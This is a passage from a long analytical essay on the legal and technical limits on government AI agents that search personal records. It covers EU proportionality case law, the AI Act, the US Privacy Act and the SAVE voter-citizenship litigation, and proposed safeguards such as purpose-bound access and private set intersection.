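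The federal government wants similar powers for the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police. Köver (2026) reports in *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig* that eight experts discussed its draft laws before a parliamentary committee on 21 September 2026, and that nearly all of them except the police representatives wanted changes. Some wanted parliament to drop the plans. Markus Löffelmann, a law professor, told the committee that automated analysis was probably the most powerful instrument lawmakers had had to decide on in 25 years, and that the basic work on it had not yet been done. The Criminal Police Office's vice-president, by contrast, praised wording that leaves the choice of technology open. Such wording suits an agency whose tools change every year, but under the 2023 ruling, lawmakers who leave the methods open must accept a higher threshold.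 Rohrbach (2026) adds in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* that the drafts leave questions about discrimination, human control and legal remedies unanswered. Parliament does not seem to have voted on the drafts by early December 2026.

### Two rulings from the EU's own court

The Court of Justice of the European Union has ruled on a much simpler transfer, in which Romania's tax authority sent the national health insurance fund the declared incomes of self-employed people. The fund used these to demand unpaid contributions. Smaranda Bara and others sued because nobody had told them about the transfer. In 2015 the court held that EU law does not let one public body pass personal data to another for further use without informing the people concerned.

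Romania relied on a statute on sharing data with the fund, but it covered only data needed to show that someone was insured. A person could be insured without any taxable income, so the statute did not cover income data. The details were in a protocol between the two agencies that the government had never officially published. *Bara* is therefore mainly about the first of the five questions, and an agreement between two departments is not enough to settle it. The ruling does not require agencies to notify people before every query, because the GDPR makes an exception where a law expressly provides for the transfer and protects people's interests. But the law must specify which data goes to which body, which is difficult for an agent whose next query depends on its last result.

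In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a Belgian human rights group challenged an EU directive that makes airlines send every passenger's booking details to national police units, which compare them with databases and with criteria for suspicious travel. The court upheld the directive by reading it very narrowly. Police may use the data only against terrorism and serious crime with a link to air travel. A country may cover all flights within the EU only while it faces a real terrorist threat, and must otherwise pick particular routes or airports. It may not keep every passenger's data for five years, as the directive had seemed to allow.

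The directive required officials to set the criteria in advance, and the court held that this ruled out self-learning systems that change the criteria, or their weights, without human review. It reasoned that if nobody can tell why the program picked out a passenger, the officer can't check the match properly and the passenger can't contest it in court.

How the ruling applies to a language-model agent is unclear. Most such models do not learn from one search to the next, so they are not self-learning in the ruling's sense. But an agent raises the same concern because it decides afresh in each case which facts count as suspicious. The ruling interprets one directive and does not bind a welfare office. An agency that wanted to follow its reasoning anyway would have the agent apply a written list of criteria and show which ones each person met.

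### Automated decisions and the AI Act

EU rules on automated decisions apply alongside the proportionality test. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made by software alone, if the decision has legal consequences for them or affects them to a similar degree. A law can allow such decisions if it protects people's rights and interests. A separate directive sets a comparable rule for the police, under which people must at least be able to get a human to intervene.

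Agencies tend to reply that their software only advises. A 2023 ruling by the EU court made that reply harder to defend. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. The rule may therefore apply when an official always investigates the top fifty names on a list. In the SyRI case, the Hague court did not decide whether Article 22 applied, but it found that a risk report significantly affected a person even if no investigation followed.

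The AI Act, which the EU passed in 2024, regulates the systems themselves. Two of its bans have applied since February 2025. One forbids predicting that a person will commit a crime purely from a profile or personality traits. The other forbids scoring people on their behaviour over time if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, which is close to a ban on one kind of function creep. (It leaves alone lawful evaluations for a specific purpose, and most agencies will argue that theirs is one.)

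Most government agents that handle personal records will more likely count as "high-risk", so they are legal if they meet certain conditions. The category includes systems that assess whether people qualify for public benefits or that profile people in criminal investigations. Police analysis tools usually belong in it, according to *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* (Pfeffer, 2026). The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow preparatory task, but never those that profile people, so an agency could not avoid these conditions by describing its dossiers as preparation.

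Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, document how the system works, and build in automatic logs and a way for people to oversee it. Before using such a system, public bodies must assess its effect on fundamental rights. They must also assign trained staff to oversee it, keep the logs for at least six months, and in most cases tell people that it is being used on them.

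These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems like these, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act as passed in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply. For now, the main limits on these searches are the courts' test and the data protection rules.

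### Two requests compared

Suppose two requests are made in an EU country. In the first, a benefits office asks the tax authority whether one claimant earned more than €800 in March, the limit for her benefit, and receives a yes or no answer. In the second, a council asks a software agent to profile all 4,000 households in a district using any records it can access, and to list those likely to be committing benefit fraud.

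| Question | Income check on one claimant | Profile of every household |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear legal basis | The benefits law names the fact, the sender and the use, and the claim form mentions the check | A clause allows sharing "to combat fraud", and residents can't foresee which records the agent will read |
| Legitimate aim | Paying the right amount | Combating fraud |
| Suitability | Yes, if the tax records show income for March alone | Probably, but nobody has measured it |
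| Necessity | Payslips would reveal more, such as her employer and hours | A narrower search would find most of the fraud, but not all |
| Fair balance | One fact about a person who asked for money | Thousands of dossiers, mostly on people who asked for nothing |

The income check passes the proportionality test fairly easily. It could still fail on suitability if the tax authority held only a yearly total, which was then averaged, as in Robodebt. If a "yes" stopped her benefit automatically, the office would also need a law that allows this and a way for her to object. It would be simplest for a staff member to first ask her about March.

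The district search probably fails at the first question, since a clause that vague is unlikely to have satisfied *Bara*. Suppose parliament fixes that with a detailed law. Say that 1,000 of the 4,000 households claim a benefit, 50 of those are committing fraud, and the agent finds 45 of them. Checking only the claimants' incomes would find 35. This narrower check is less effective, so the agent passes the necessity test.

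It is therefore important, on the last question, to count only the cases that depended on the profiles. Of the 45 cases the council will present as the benefit, it could have found 35 without the profiles, so the agent added ten. Finding those ten took 4,000 household profiles, or 400 for each extra case, and 3,000 of the profiles describe households that claim nothing.

The German court wrote its scale for the police, but it is a useful guide here. Under that scale, a search with unlimited data and an open method is justified only by a danger to something like life or liberty, and benefit fraud is not such a danger. The SyRI judgment supports the same conclusion. SyRI at least used warning signs that officials had fixed in advance, even if they kept them secret, whereas this agent has no fixed signs to publish.

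The council could repair its plan by limiting the search to claimants, publishing a list of the records and criteria it would use, and having an independent body approve the combination. The search would then be close to running the income check a thousand times. A stronger reason could also justify a broader search. If a father has threatened to kill his child and the family has disappeared, officials know of a specific danger to someone's life, and searching every record on that one household could well be proportionate.

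### Is the balance only a judge's opinion?

Privacy and money can't be measured in the same unit, so two careful judges could weigh the same search and disagree. The Dutch privacy scholar Bart van der Sloot, in *The individual in the big data era*, thinks that European judges created this problem. In his account, the Convention's drafters meant necessity as a yes-or-no question, to be answered without weighing interests. Police may enter a house if they have reason to think that a murder weapon is inside, but not just because a famous footballer lives there. Once judges began balancing interests instead, privacy became one interest among others, and a strong enough public interest can always override it.

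But the yes-or-no version also requires judgement, because whether police need to enter a house to look for a stolen bicycle depends on how much a bicycle matters. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy, the best-known defender of balancing, argues that it is rational because it follows the rule that the more a measure intrudes on a right, the more important its aim has to be. Judges must then give reasons for their assessments of both the intrusion and the aim, and others can challenge those reasons. Alexy's rule alone would be too abstract to guide a police force's daily decisions. The German scale comes closer to doing so, since a lawyer can tell which row a draft law belongs in.

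Bäuerle's count better supports the critics. If the court has told lawmakers to fix their laws in almost three dozen cases, lawmakers have learned that overreaching has few consequences for them. They can pass a broad law, keep it in force for the years a complaint takes, and then pass a narrower one.

Courts also require little proof that these systems work. The Hague judges did not ask for evidence that SyRI found fraud, and the German judges accepted the state governments' account of why police needed the software. In the passenger case, the EU court considered the system suitable even though it noted that human checks had found at least five out of six people flagged in 2018 and 2019 to be false matches. There is a decent argument for this restraint, because judges can't run experiments and elected governments should be free to try things that may fail. But that doesn't mean an unproven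 benefit should weigh as much as a proven one. A court could defer to the government on suitability and still give little weight to unmeasured savings when it assesses the fair balance. Parliaments could make such powers expire unless a test with a comparison group shows that they work.

Van der Sloot's deeper objection is that the method starts from harm to one person. The European Court of Human Rights normally hears only people whom a measure has directly and significantly harmed, and it turns away complaints about future or hypothetical harm and cases brought on behalf of society. People whose records an agent has read usually don't know it. If one of them gets to court, judges may weigh that resident's slight loss of privacy against the whole country's interest in stopping fraud. The resident will then lose nearly every time, even if the combined losses of all 4,000 households would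 outweigh the gain.

Some courts have found ways around this. The German judges counted an interference with the rights of everyone whose data the police analyse, so they weighed more than one person's interests. The European Court of Human Rights has made an exception for secret surveillance, and in *Roman Zakharov v Russia* (2015) it let a man challenge a phone-tapping system without proving that anyone had tapped his phone. In the SyRI case, the Hague court rejected the claims of the two individuals who had joined the case and ruled in favour of the organisations.

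Van der Sloot favours rules on how data holders must behave, whether or not anyone can show harm. The SyRI judgment already comes close to this. Neither the organisations nor the judges identified anyone whom a risk report had wronged, and the court struck down the law because the State had kept its model secret and let the agencies approve their own searches.

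## What limits does United States law set?

American courts have no general proportionality test for searches of government files, so a person who objects to a search has to show that it breaks a particular rule. The usual candidates are the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and the Privacy Act of 1974, which regulates the records federal agencies keep on people. The Fourth Amendment hardly applies to files the government already holds. Congress passed the Privacy Act to cover those files, but with large exceptions.

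### When is reading a file a "search"?

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), officials conduct a search in the constitutional sense when they physically intrude on a protected place, such as a home, or violate an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. They normally need a warrant first, which a judge grants only if there is probable cause (roughly, good reason to expect evidence of a crime).

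Both tests concern how officials obtain information, not what they do with it later. Suppose Ann Marsh lived in Ohio. Police who wanted to enter her flat to see who sleeps there would need a warrant. An agent that worked out the same thing from her school, benefits and housing records would normally not need one, because the government already has those records. There are limited exceptions. In 2019 a federal appeals court in New York held that searching communications the National Security Agency had already intercepted could need its own review under the Fourth Amendment, but private emails are very different from tenancy records.

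Ann Marsh also supplied most of these facts herself. Under the third-party doctrine, people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in what they voluntarily tell someone else, because they take the risk that the other person will pass it on. In 1976 the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to a customer's bank records.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court limited the third-party doctrine in a ruling it called narrow. Investigators had obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone location records without a warrant. The Court reasoned that such records reveal a great deal about a person and that people don't really choose to share them, because modern life requires a phone and the phone creates the records automatically.

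The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) went further. Police investigating a credit union robbery in Virginia got a warrant requiring Google to produce anonymous location data for every phone within 150 metres around the time of the robbery. They narrowed the list in two more steps to three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The Court held on 29 June that the police had carried out a search, even though they had obtained only about two hours of Chatrie's movements. It left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant made that search reasonable.

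The government can therefore no longer argue that a small amount of location data doesn't count. That helps Ann Marsh little, because the Court treated location records as far more revealing than bank records, and a housing file looks more like a bank record. She could point out that a benefits claimant has even less choice about sharing information than a phone user, and argue that many dull records, once joined, reveal as much as a trail of movements. The Congressional Research Service mentions an appeals court that accepted footage from a camera on a pole but worried about combining such footage with AI "to build a far more comprehensive portrait of an individual's life". Another appeals court ruled against an aerial programme that filmed much of Baltimore for 12 hours a day. Both cases were about watching people, though, and no court seems to have applied the idea to ordinary files that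 agencies already hold.

### Buying what would otherwise need a warrant

Agencies can also buy data. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* reports that US Special Operations Command bought location data collected from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that includes some people's browsing history. Agencies argue that *Carpenter* covers only records they force a company to hand over, and that they therefore need no warrant for records they buy.

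This argument has some force, since any advertiser can buy the same data and it would be odd if a shop could see records that detectives couldn't. But a shop can't arrest or deport anyone. *Chatrie* doesn't settle the question, and both sides can cite it. The Court found a reasonable expectation of privacy in the location records themselves, which would seem to hold no matter who buys them. But it also wrote that police intrude on that privacy when they "demand the information", which a buyer does not do.

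In 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying certain data they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The bill passed 219 to 199, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework*, but the Senate never took it up. A 2024 policy for intelligence agencies calls for extra protection for "sensitive" purchased data and lets each agency decide which of its data are sensitive.

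Language models make these purchases more useful to an agency that also has its own files. As Just Security explains, older software typically linked two data sets through a shared detail, such as a name or phone number. A model can sometimes identify an anonymous writer from the content and style of a post, so an agency may be able to link a purchased data set to its own files even after the seller has removed the names.

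### The Privacy Act's rule and its exceptions

The Privacy Act grew out of the 1960s fight over the National Data Center. The federal judge Sparkle Sooknanan (2026), in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*, quotes material from when the Act was passed about making it "legally impossible" for the government to assemble "anything resembling a '1984' personal dossier on a citizen".

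The Privacy Act's basic rule is that a federal agency may not disclose a person's record to anyone, including another agency, without that person's written consent. The Act protects citizens and permanent residents, but not other immigrants. Agencies must keep records accurate enough to treat people fairly. For each "system of records", a group of records that staff look up by name or number, they must publish a notice that lists whose records it holds, where they come from and who may receive them. The public gets at least 30 days to comment on a new use.

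The consent rule has a dozen exceptions. One covers employees of the same agency who need the record for their work, and another covers written requests from law enforcement agencies. The most important is routine use, which lets an agency disclose a record for a published purpose "compatible with the purpose for which it was collected".

American judges disagree about what "compatible" means. Judge Gregory Katsas describes two approaches in his dissent in the D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026). Some judges think a new use is compatible unless it conflicts with the original purpose or frustrates it. Almost any use passes that test, since using a school's record to find a tenant doesn't stop the school from teaching. Other courts require "some meaningful degree of convergence" between the purposes, but the result still depends heavily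 on how broadly a judge describes the original one. Checking voters is a different purpose if Social Security collected citizenship data to run its own programmes, but it fits quite well if the purpose was to establish what people are eligible for, which is roughly how Katsas describes it. The European test, by contrast, requires an agency to consider what will happen to the person.

Law enforcement agencies can also exempt many of their systems from the duties to keep records accurate and to let people see and correct them. The Act therefore gives people the least protection against some of the most harmful errors, such as those that can lead to an arrest.

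People who sue under the Act seldom get much. Stanmore Cooper, a pilot, hid his HIV infection from the aviation authorities but disclosed it to Social Security when he claimed disability benefits. Investigators found him by comparing a list of about 45,000 pilots with Social Security's files. He sued over the distress this caused him, but in 2012 the Supreme Court held that the Act compensates only proven financial loss, even if the agencies broke it. Most of the harm caused by an accurate dossier is non-financial, like Cooper's. The Act also gives judges little express power to stop unlawful sharing, so organisations that want to stop it usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside unlawful agency decisions.

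### The matching rules of 1988

Congress passed the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act in 1988. It applies mainly when agencies compare computer files to check who qualifies for federal benefits or to recover overpayments. They need a written matching agreement that states the purpose, legal authority and expected results. Before an agency cuts anyone's benefit because of a match, it must normally verify the result independently, a step Robodebt left to the people it billed, and give the person a chance to contest it.

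These rules largely do not cover the newer systems. They generally exclude a comparison made only to find people to deport, because it is not a check on benefits. Congress also had in mind a computer comparing two lists in a single run. An agent that looks up one person in five systems is probably not running a matching program, but it is unclear whether doing the same for 10,000 people in a row would count as one.

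The 1988 law also provides that nothing in it authorises a "national data bank" or the direct linking of agencies' computer systems. This clause only withholds permission, so it does not prevent linking that another statute permits.

### DOGE and other suits

In early 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) got access to files at Social Security, the Treasury and other agencies. The government argued that the exception for employees who need a record covered them, because they were working for each agency and needed the records to find fraud and modernise its systems. A Maryland judge blocked their access at Social Security, but in June 2025 the Supreme Court let it resume while the case continued, with three justices dissenting. That August an appeals court sided with the government over access at the Treasury, the Department of Education and the federal personnel office.

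In January 2026 the government corrected what it had told the Maryland court. DOGE staff at Social Security had shared data through an outside server that the agency had not approved. One of them had signed an agreement with a political group that wanted help analysing voter rolls, but the agency had no evidence that the group had received its data. *Privacy, Trust, and Effective Government*, from the Office of Congresswoman Trahan, lists other incidents, including a whistleblower's allegation that DOGE engineers had taken gigabytes of sensitive data from the National Labor Relations Board.

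Tax records have their own, stricter statute, which gives judges more law to apply. In November 2025 a judge in Washington found that the IRS had broken that statute by giving ICE the addresses of about 47,000 people. But in February 2026 an appeals court in a separate case refused to block the sharing. Rulings in the Medicaid litigation have been just as mixed.

### How a voter list travels through SAVE

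The fullest test of the privacy statutes so far concerns SAVE, a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) system. For nearly four decades, officials used it mainly to check the immigration status of people applying for benefits. They looked up one person at a time, using a DHS number, and the system could not normally confirm the citizenship of someone born in the United States.

In March 2025 President Trump ordered DHS and the Social Security Administration to help states check voters' citizenship. By late May, DHS had connected SAVE to Social Security's files. States could now search by Social Security number, check people born in the country, and upload whole lists. Queries rose from about 25 million in fiscal year 2024 to 200 million the next year, according to Katsas. A bulk check works like this:

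1. A state official fills in a spreadsheet with each voter's name, date of birth and Social Security number (the last four digits will do), gives the reason for the check, and uploads it.
2. SAVE automatically sends these details to Social Security.
3. Social Security compares them with its master file. For each voter it returns a true or false for the number, the name and the birth date, plus codes for citizenship, place of birth and death. If the state supplied only four digits and the record matches, Social Security also gives DHS the full number.
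4. If the result suggests a non-citizen and a DHS number is available, SAVE searches other federal databases. DHS staff may then look by hand.
5. The state receives an answer for each voter, such as "U.S. Citizen", an immigration status, a sign that the person has died, or a request for more information.

DHS tells states to ask for proof of citizenship from any voter whom SAVE does not confirm as a citizen.

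SAVE is a fixed matching program, not an agent, because its designers decided in advance where each query goes. It is closer to the federated model than to a warehouse, since Social Security keeps its own file. Sooknanan nevertheless calls it a centralised database, with some justification, because DHS keeps a record of each check for ten years. If a state uploads its whole voter roll, DHS ends up holding much of it.

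### Citizens whom the records call foreigners

People don't have to tell Social Security when they become citizens, so someone who got a number as an immigrant and later naturalised may remain a non-citizen in its files for decades. This doesn't harm the agency's own work, since the change need not affect anyone's benefits. Social Security warned that its citizenship data were accurate for its own programmes but might be out of date for other purposes. DHS noted internally that the data "could cause incomplete or false results".

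One voter in the lawsuit, called J. Doe 6 in court papers, had tried and failed to correct the entry before the November 2025 elections. In Texas, officials required some citizens to prove their citizenship after a SAVE check and cancelled the registrations of others.

Few measurements of the error rate exist. The Washington Times (2026) reported that a quarter of the voters SAVE had flagged in Travis County, Texas, had already proved their citizenship. The true share of wrong flags there is probably higher, because some of the others may have been citizens who had never had to prove it. The county may not be typical, however. In October 2025, the Texas secretary of state announced that SAVE had flagged 2,724 possible non-citizens among the state's more than 18 million voters. As with the fraud screen described earlier, a supporter can rightly say that the check flagged fewer than one voter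 in 6,000, and a critic can rightly say that at least a quarter of the flags in Travis County were wrong.

A wrong flag is an inconvenience for a voter who opens the letter and has her papers at hand. If the letter goes to an old address, the voter may not learn about the flag until she is at the polling station.

### The judgment of 22 June 2026

The League of Women Voters, which registers voters, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center sued in September 2025. In June 2026 Judge Sooknanan ruled for them and set aside the new version of SAVE. She held that the overhaul broke three statutes and that Congress had not authorised it.

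The Social Security Act forbids officials to disclose Social Security numbers and related records that the government obtains or keeps under laws passed since October 1990. The Privacy Act forbids sharing records without consent, and the judge did not accept voter checks as an exception. DHS also launched the system in May 2025 without the required notice. It published the notice only on 31 October, after the lawsuit began, although its own documents from July and September described the new system as "not in compliance" with the Act. The judge also found the decision arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act. OPB's *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters* (2026) reported that the Justice Department promised to keep defending SAVE.

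The ruling conflicted with another one. Florida and three other states had sued DHS in 2024 because SAVE did too little, and had settled in return for bulk searches and searches by Social Security number. On 7 July a federal judge in Florida ordered DHS to restore those features for the four states.

The government asked the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to suspend Sooknanan's order. The court refused on 4 September by two votes to one, largely because the government had raised its main arguments about the Social Security Act only after losing. The majority also doubted those arguments. The government had said that SAVE gives states only a person's citizenship or death information. The judges replied that Social Security gives DHS full numbers it did not have before, and that confirming a number may itself disclose it, since whoever supplied the number learns that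 it is correct. On that view, even narrow checks with yes-or-no answers, in SAVE or elsewhere, are disclosures that need a legal basis.

Katsas would have let the system run. He argued that the 1990 restriction doesn't apply because Social Security gathers these records under much older laws, and that states learn nothing protected because they supply the names and numbers themselves. In his view, the late notices fixed the earlier failure to publish any. He also asked how states could keep non-citizens off the rolls, as federal law requires, if the federal government would not tell them who the non-citizens are. That is a fair question, although states could still use the older version of SAVE.

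### The Supreme Court's stay

On 25 September the Supreme Court granted the stay, which suspends Sooknanan's order during the appeal. Its unsigned opinion in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026) first considered standing, the rule that only someone with a real injury can sue. Social Security's records still listed one of the League's members, a naturalised citizen in Louisiana, as a non-citizen, so she would probably have had to send in proof of citizenship to stay registered. The Court found that the League probably had standing because this burden was a sufficient injury.

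This is more generous than the usual European rule that van der Sloot criticises, because the woman had not yet lost anything. But it helps only people the system is likely to flag. Sooknanan had also accepted the disclosure of private data as an injury in itself, but the Supreme Court relied on the extra proof. It therefore remains unsettled whether a voter whom SAVE correctly confirms as a citizen could sue over the search of her records.

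On the substance, the Court thought the government would probably win because of section 1373 of the immigration laws, a 1996 provision. "Notwithstanding any other provision of Federal, State, or local law", two of its clauses bar agencies and officials from acting to "prohibit, or in any way restrict" the exchange with DHS of information about a person's immigration status or, in one clause, citizenship. The majority reasoned that if nobody may block such exchanges, Congress must have authorised DHS to request and receive the information. Otherwise a Social Security official would break section 1373 by refusing a request and the privacy laws by agreeing to it. The majority thought Congress was unlikely to have wanted that, so section 1373 probably overrides the privacy laws. A third clause requires DHS to answer when a state asks about someone's status.

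Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, with the Court's two other liberal justices. She read the "notwithstanding" clauses more literally than the majority did. In her view, they forbid agencies and officials to restrict the exchange, but when Congress makes a record confidential, the restriction comes from the law rather than an official. The majority called this distinction illusory because someone always has to invoke the law to refuse a request.

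Jackson's reading seems closer to the words of the clauses, while the majority's gives officials a clearer instruction. The D.C. Circuit made a point that also favours Jackson. In the same 1996 legislation, Congress expressly allowed Social Security to match names and numbers for checks on employees, and limited what the agency could reveal. Congress would hardly have needed to do so if section 1373 had already overridden the confidentiality rules.

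Jackson also objected to how the majority weighed the harms. *Jackson blasts Supreme Court decision reviving Trump voter-purge database* (Stella) quotes her as writing that burdening "even a few lawful voters" outweighs any harm to a government that probably lacks the authority it claims. The majority stressed that DHS has a duty to answer states and was unable to use the system it thinks best for the job.

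### If the stay's reading became law

A stay is a prediction of how the case will end, and the judges based this one on short, hurried arguments. The D.C. Circuit still has to decide the appeal, and the Supreme Court could then hear the case in full and change its mind. Democracy Docket's *DC DOGE Personal Data Consolidation Challenge* lists the government's brief on 6 November and one from Texas on 13 November, with 14 states in support, but no decision yet. Meanwhile, SAVE is running nationwide. Federal law bars most states from mass removals of voters in the 90 days before a federal election, so the stay could have little effect on voter rolls before the November midterms, but it can have more now that they are over.

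If the Supreme Court's reading prevailed, any agency could send DHS information about someone's citizenship or immigration status, despite the Privacy Act's consent rule or a confidentiality clause in another statute. The Act would then do little to limit this large category of sharing, but it would still apply when, say, the Department of Education sends a student's file to the Treasury.

The next dispute would be over what counts as information "regarding" a person's status. In 2019 the federal appeals court that covers California read the phrase narrowly, to include a person's status but not their address. On that reading, section 1373 would not help ICE get addresses. But the 1952 clause from the Medicaid case covers identity and location, so an officer could use the two statutes together to get most of the information needed to find someone.

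The government already plans to do more than answer states' questions. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. California* concerns an order for DHS to compile "State Citizenship Lists" and send them to the states. The Court granted the government a stay in that case too, in August 2026. The Asian Law Caucus' *Amicus brief* (2026) argues that the lists would repeat SAVE's mistakes about naturalised citizens.

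### Rewriting the Privacy Act

In February 2026, Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress from Massachusetts, published a plan to rewrite the Act. Her office argues that the Act requires much the same paperwork for a harmless staff directory as for an investigative database, so agencies struggle to do simple things while risky uses get too little attention.

The plan would regulate an agency's purpose for using data instead of the system that stores the data. A list of permitted purposes would replace routine use and the exception for employees who need a record. A president could no longer authorise a new purpose by executive order, which is how the SAVE overhaul began. Agencies would need approval to use commercial data. People could claim compensation for non-financial harm, so someone in Cooper's position might win, and judges could order an agency to stop. A new investigative body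 in the legislative branch would watch how agencies use their most sensitive systems.

For agents, the change from systems to purposes is probably the most valuable part, because the law would then cover function creep in which an agent uses its standing access to the same databases for a new purpose.

Bloch-Wehba (2026) also argues in *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3* that the Act needs wider coverage and independent oversight. Wider coverage would matter a great deal for people the Act now leaves out, such as temporary visa holders.

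There are serious objections to these proposals. Agencies rely on routine use for thousands of ordinary disclosures, and a list of permitted purposes would either be very long or leave out something people need. Broad terms such as "programme integrity" would recreate the problem the list was meant to solve. The Act's minimum award is $1,000 per person, so compensation for an unlawful transfer of the 78 million Medicaid records could in theory reach $78 billion. Taxpayers would pay this, rather than the officials who broke the law, though supporters would still call it a deterrent. An investigative body that answers to Congress while inspecting the executive's systems would almost certainly face a constitutional challenge.

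The SAVE case suggests that strengthening the Privacy Act might not be enough. If section 1373 overrides the present Act "notwithstanding any other provision" of law, it might override a stronger one as well. To prevent that, Congress would have to amend section 1373 too, or state in the new Act that the Act applies despite section 1373.

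## What safeguards can be built into the agent?

Engineers can build limits into the agent's software so that forbidden queries fail. These limits supplement legal ones, which another statute can override and officials can ignore.

### The first proposals

In *Intelligent Software Agents*, written for the privacy regulators of the Netherlands and Ontario, Borking, van Eck and Siepel (1999) studied agents that would shop and book tickets for their owners. They proposed that an independent body examine how an agent works and certify it with a digital signature on the source code. The agent would log all its actions so that its owner could check them. An "identity protector" would release personal details only when a task needed them. This filter would sit between the owner and the agent or between the agent and the outside world.

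Certification works poorly for language models. A signature can show that nobody has changed a model's files, but the model's behaviour still changes with every new instruction and record. An examiner can test samples of that behaviour but can't predict from the files what the agent will do.

Borking and colleagues also looked at agents that collect data about people other than their owners, as a government's agent does. They thought it very difficult to enforce measures on such agents, because the owners may have no direct relationship with the people affected. They recommended placing the protection at the databases instead, through identity checks, access control and logging. This advice still holds, because a database can refuse a query regardless of what led the agent to send it.

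Schermer proposed rules specifically for surveillance agents. The law would set an agent's purpose, data sources and how long it could run, and bar it from areas such as political activity. Investigators could use the result of a pattern search as a lead but not as evidence in court. An agent would never have more authority than its user, and would have to present a digital warrant to obtain private data. Schermer considered barring adaptive agents from opening any source not named in the warrant, but admitted that this would also remove the benefit of using them.

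He also adopted three technical measures from the researcher K. A. Taipale: software rules about who may use which data, disclosure of identity in stages, and strong credentials with tamper-proof logs. Most current designs refine one of these measures.

### Access for one case at a time

Under purpose-bound access, an official must enter a case number and a purpose before using the agent. A gatekeeper program, separate from the language model, checks that the case is open, belongs to that official and names the person whose records are requested. It also checks that this type of case allows access to the requested databases. If every check passes, the program issues a digital pass that the databases accept. The pass might cover one person, two databases and three queries, and expire after an hour or when the case closes.

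Approval for a tenancy check on Ann Marsh might cover only the housing file and the population register. The language model could still write a query to the school's database, but the database would reject it. An investigator with a new purpose would need a new approval, which restores some of the friction that standing access removes.

If the gatekeeper checks only that a case number has the right number of digits, an official can invent one or borrow a colleague's. A better gatekeeper looks up the case, but an official can still open a case in order to search, and a vague purpose still allows almost any search. Expiry stops future queries but doesn't affect the paragraph the agent has already written.

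### Answers in place of records

Officials often receive a whole record when they need only one fact. In September 2025, Estonian police dealing with a firearms licence asked for medical information and received an ambulance record. *Estonia's Patient Privacy Breach* (Teige, 2026) reports that the state's health data centre admitted in November 2026 that it lacked a sufficient legal basis for supplying the record. The country's data protection inspectorate then formally warned the police. According to *Watchdog Warns Police Over Patient Records* (Teige, 2026), the force's own review had missed the case, and officers must now consider whether a narrower question would be enough.

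A database can enforce the narrower question by returning only "yes" or "no". But an agent can get round this by asking repeatedly. Suppose a claimant's income was between €0 and €1,023, and the agent may ask whether she earned more than any amount it chooses. It asks about €511 first, then about the middle of whichever half remains. Each answer halves the range, so ten questions reveal her income to the euro (2 to the power of 10 is 1,024). A clerk would find this tedious, but an agent can do it in seconds. The database should therefore fix the threshold at the legal limit and count the questions about each person, whoever asks them.

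If the agent returns only a "yes" or "no", the official also cannot spot mistakes that the record itself might have revealed, such as a payslip that belongs to someone else.

Under staged disclosure, the agent searches records in which codes replace names, and a judge or supervisor decides whether a result justifies revealing who it concerns. SyRI did something similar, although government analysts decided whom to name. The method fails if the remaining details identify the person. For example, a file may show that a mother of one left a certain block of flats in January, and agents are good at working out identities from such details. Schermer noted that people may feel watched even with names hidden, since the agent searches everyone's records before anybody decides whose name to reveal.

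### Comparing two lists without showing them

Private set intersection lets two agencies find the people who are on both their lists without showing each other the remaining names. Suppose a pension fund pays Ann, Ben and Cal, and a death register lists Ben and Dee. One common version works like this:

1. Both agencies use the same public rule to turn each identity number into a starting number. Here Ann becomes 2, Ben 7, Cal 12 and Dee 4.
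2. Each agency chooses a secret power. The fund chooses 3 and the register chooses 5.
3. The fund raises its numbers to the power of 3, divides by 47 and keeps the remainders. Ben's 7 becomes 343, which leaves 14. The fund sends these remainders to the register.
4. The register raises them to the power of 5, again keeps the remainders after dividing by 47, and returns them in the same order.
5. The register does the same to its own starting numbers, shuffles the results and sends them to the fund, which raises them to the power of 3 and keeps the remainders.
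6. The fund looks for numbers that appear in both final lists.

| List | Person | Starting number | After the list owner's secret power | After both powers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fund | Ann | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Fund | Ben | 7 | 14 | 3 |
| Fund | Cal | 12 | 36 | 18 |
| Register | Ben | 7 | 28 | 3 |
| Register | Dee | 4 | 37 | 34 |

The order of the powers makes no difference, so Ben ends up as 3 on both lists. The fund sees that its second entry matches and stops his pension. It can't tell that 34 stands for Dee, and the register learns only that the fund sent three entries. With numbers this small, either side could try every power, but real systems use numbers far too large for that. This method protects privacy more than the US Treasury's death check, in which the Treasury sees the agencies' lists.

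The method cannot verify that a list is honest. An agency that wanted to know who was in drug treatment could submit the whole electoral roll as its client list. Someone independent therefore has to approve the lists, or at least cap their length. The method also needs exact matches, because one wrong digit in an identity number produces a completely different result. It works well where agencies share reliable identity numbers, but handles poorly the misspelt names and old addresses that make record linkage hard.

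### Logs that show tampering, and copies that don't disappear

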